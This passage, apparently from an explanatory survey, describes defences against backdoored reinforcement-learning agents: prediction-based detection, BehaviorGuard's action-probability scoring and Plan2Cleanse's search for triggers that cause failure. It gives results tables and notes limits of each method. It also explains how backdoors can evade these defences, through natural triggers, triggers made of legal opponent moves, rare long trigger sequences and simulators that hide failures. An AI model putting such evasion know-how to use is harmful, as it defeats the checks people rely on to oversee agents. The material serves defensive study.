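Replacing a surprising state with a prediction also carries a risk when nobody is attacking. Suppose the cart uses this defence with a threshold of 0.5 cm. At 40 cm it receives a forward command, and the model predicts the average result, 40.9 cm. If the wheels slip, the sensor correctly reports 40 cm, but this differs from the prediction by more than the threshold, so the agent acts as if it were at 40.9 cm. Each later successful move adds 1 cm to the real position and 0.9 cm to the predicted one, which shrinks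 the 0.9 cm gap by 0.1 cm. The agent therefore ignores correct readings until it has made four successful moves. A threshold of 1 cm would prevent this problem, but the defence would then also accept false readings almost 1 cm from the prediction.

### Why natural triggers escape

The defence assumes that a trigger interrupts the normal sequence of states, but the lava pattern doesn't. As the agent approaches it, an accurate model predicts that the pattern will remain in view, and the observation matches. Even if the agent acted on the predicted state, that state would contain the trigger and activate the backdoor.

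A real object in front of a camera has a similar effect. The model's prediction error may rise when the piece of foam first comes into view, but any other new object would raise it just as much. From the next frame on, the model should predict that the foam will stay there. Triggers made of an opponent's legal moves escape detection in the same way.

Lowering the threshold cannot solve this problem, because there may be no unusual residual to find. Chen and colleagues ask how an attacker might plant a backdoor that a dynamics model cannot detect. One way is to use natural triggers, which Ashcraft and Karra had demonstrated two years earlier.

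### Looking for unusual action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* (2026) ignores the observations and examines the policy's action probabilities. It compares the probability p_k of each action with its mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k in clean runs:

score = ½ Σ_k [(p_k − μ_k)/σ_k]²

Suppose the cart's policy normally gives "forward", "stay" and "back" average probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. If the probabilities at one step are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, they differ from the averages by −2, 0 and 5 standard deviations. The score is ½ × (4 + 0 + 25) = 14.5, mostly because "back" has become three times as likely.

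The detector judges a whole run by combining its average score with the share of steps whose scores are rare in clean runs. The researchers found that backdoored policies have unusual action probabilities even when no trigger is present. In four Atari games, the detector distinguished clean policies from backdoored ones with an AUROC above 0.90.

During operation, after five suspicious steps in a row, *BehaviorGuard* replaces the agent's action with probability 0.5, using the most common action at the same time step in clean runs. The table compares it with SHINE and BIRD, two earlier defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. A score of 0 means the defence recovered none of the performance lost to the attack, and 1 means it recovered all of it.

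| Attack | *BehaviorGuard* | SHINE | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoors | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| False rewards within the normal range | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Sequence of image patches | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Sequence of actions in a team | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The second row shows results for the attack that edits stored actions. SHINE and BIRD rely on unusual rewards to find a trigger, which helps explain why they do worse there. *BehaviorGuard* took 35 minutes for preparation and 1,000 test runs, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

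Its weak point is again the reference. If the clean runs come from the suspect policy itself, any permanent shift in its action probabilities becomes part of the baseline. To find that shift, the defender needs runs from a policy it already trusts. But two clean policies can prefer different actions, so the defender needs several of them to learn how much variation is normal.

The replacement actions are also questionable because they depend on the time since the start of the run, not on the current state. That can work in a game that begins the same way each time, but it would be dangerous for a robot that might be anywhere after a thousand steps. The researchers acknowledge that new opponents or updated policies may require a new baseline. They have not tested attackers who train the backdoor to keep the action probabilities normal.

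### Searching for actions that cause failure

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) needs no clean data. The defender puts the suspect agent in a simulator and acts as the attacker, searching for sequences of actions that make the agent fail. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences and focuses more on those that have already lowered the agent's reward. It then replays the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

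The researchers tested this in two races between simulated robots and in a simulated mobile network where some phones could use a sequence of actions to make the controller misbehave. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one working trigger within 1,000 runs. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a second agent to find triggers.

| Environment | *Plan2Cleanse* | PolicyCleanse | Random actions |
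|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid race | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Four-legged robot race | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Network, agent responds to almost every trigger | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Network, agent responds to some triggers | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Network, agent rarely responds | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

The search found no triggers in clean agents. In the four-legged race, random actions did about as well as PolicyCleanse, so the backdoor there was fairly easy to set off. *Plan2Cleanse*'s advantage is clearest in the last two rows, where the backdoor was harder to set off.

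Once the defender knows a trigger, *Plan2Cleanse* can check for similar actions during operation. When one appears, it simulates several possible responses a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's action with the best one. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0% of the time, so part of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than from removing the backdoor. In the four-legged race, the win rate was 31.3% with *Plan2Cleanse* and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse.

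Planning can also take a lot of computation. Each replacement in the two races required about 2,000 simulated steps. In the simpler network task, each replacement required about 50 steps and took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for many network decisions.

The method avoids the problem of natural triggers because it looks for harmful results, whether or not the trigger looks unusual. But it needs a simulator that reproduces those results. If the same developer supplied both the agent and the simulator, the simulator could suppress the failure during the search.

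The search can also miss rare triggers, as the researchers acknowledge. It works best when part of a trigger already makes the agent perform worse, because the drop in performance can guide the search toward the rest. Suppose an opponent has three possible moves and the backdoor responds only to one exact sequence of ten moves, out of 59,049 possible sequences. If the first nine moves have no effect, the search has to try sequences at random, and 1,000 different attempts would find the trigger less than 2% of the time.
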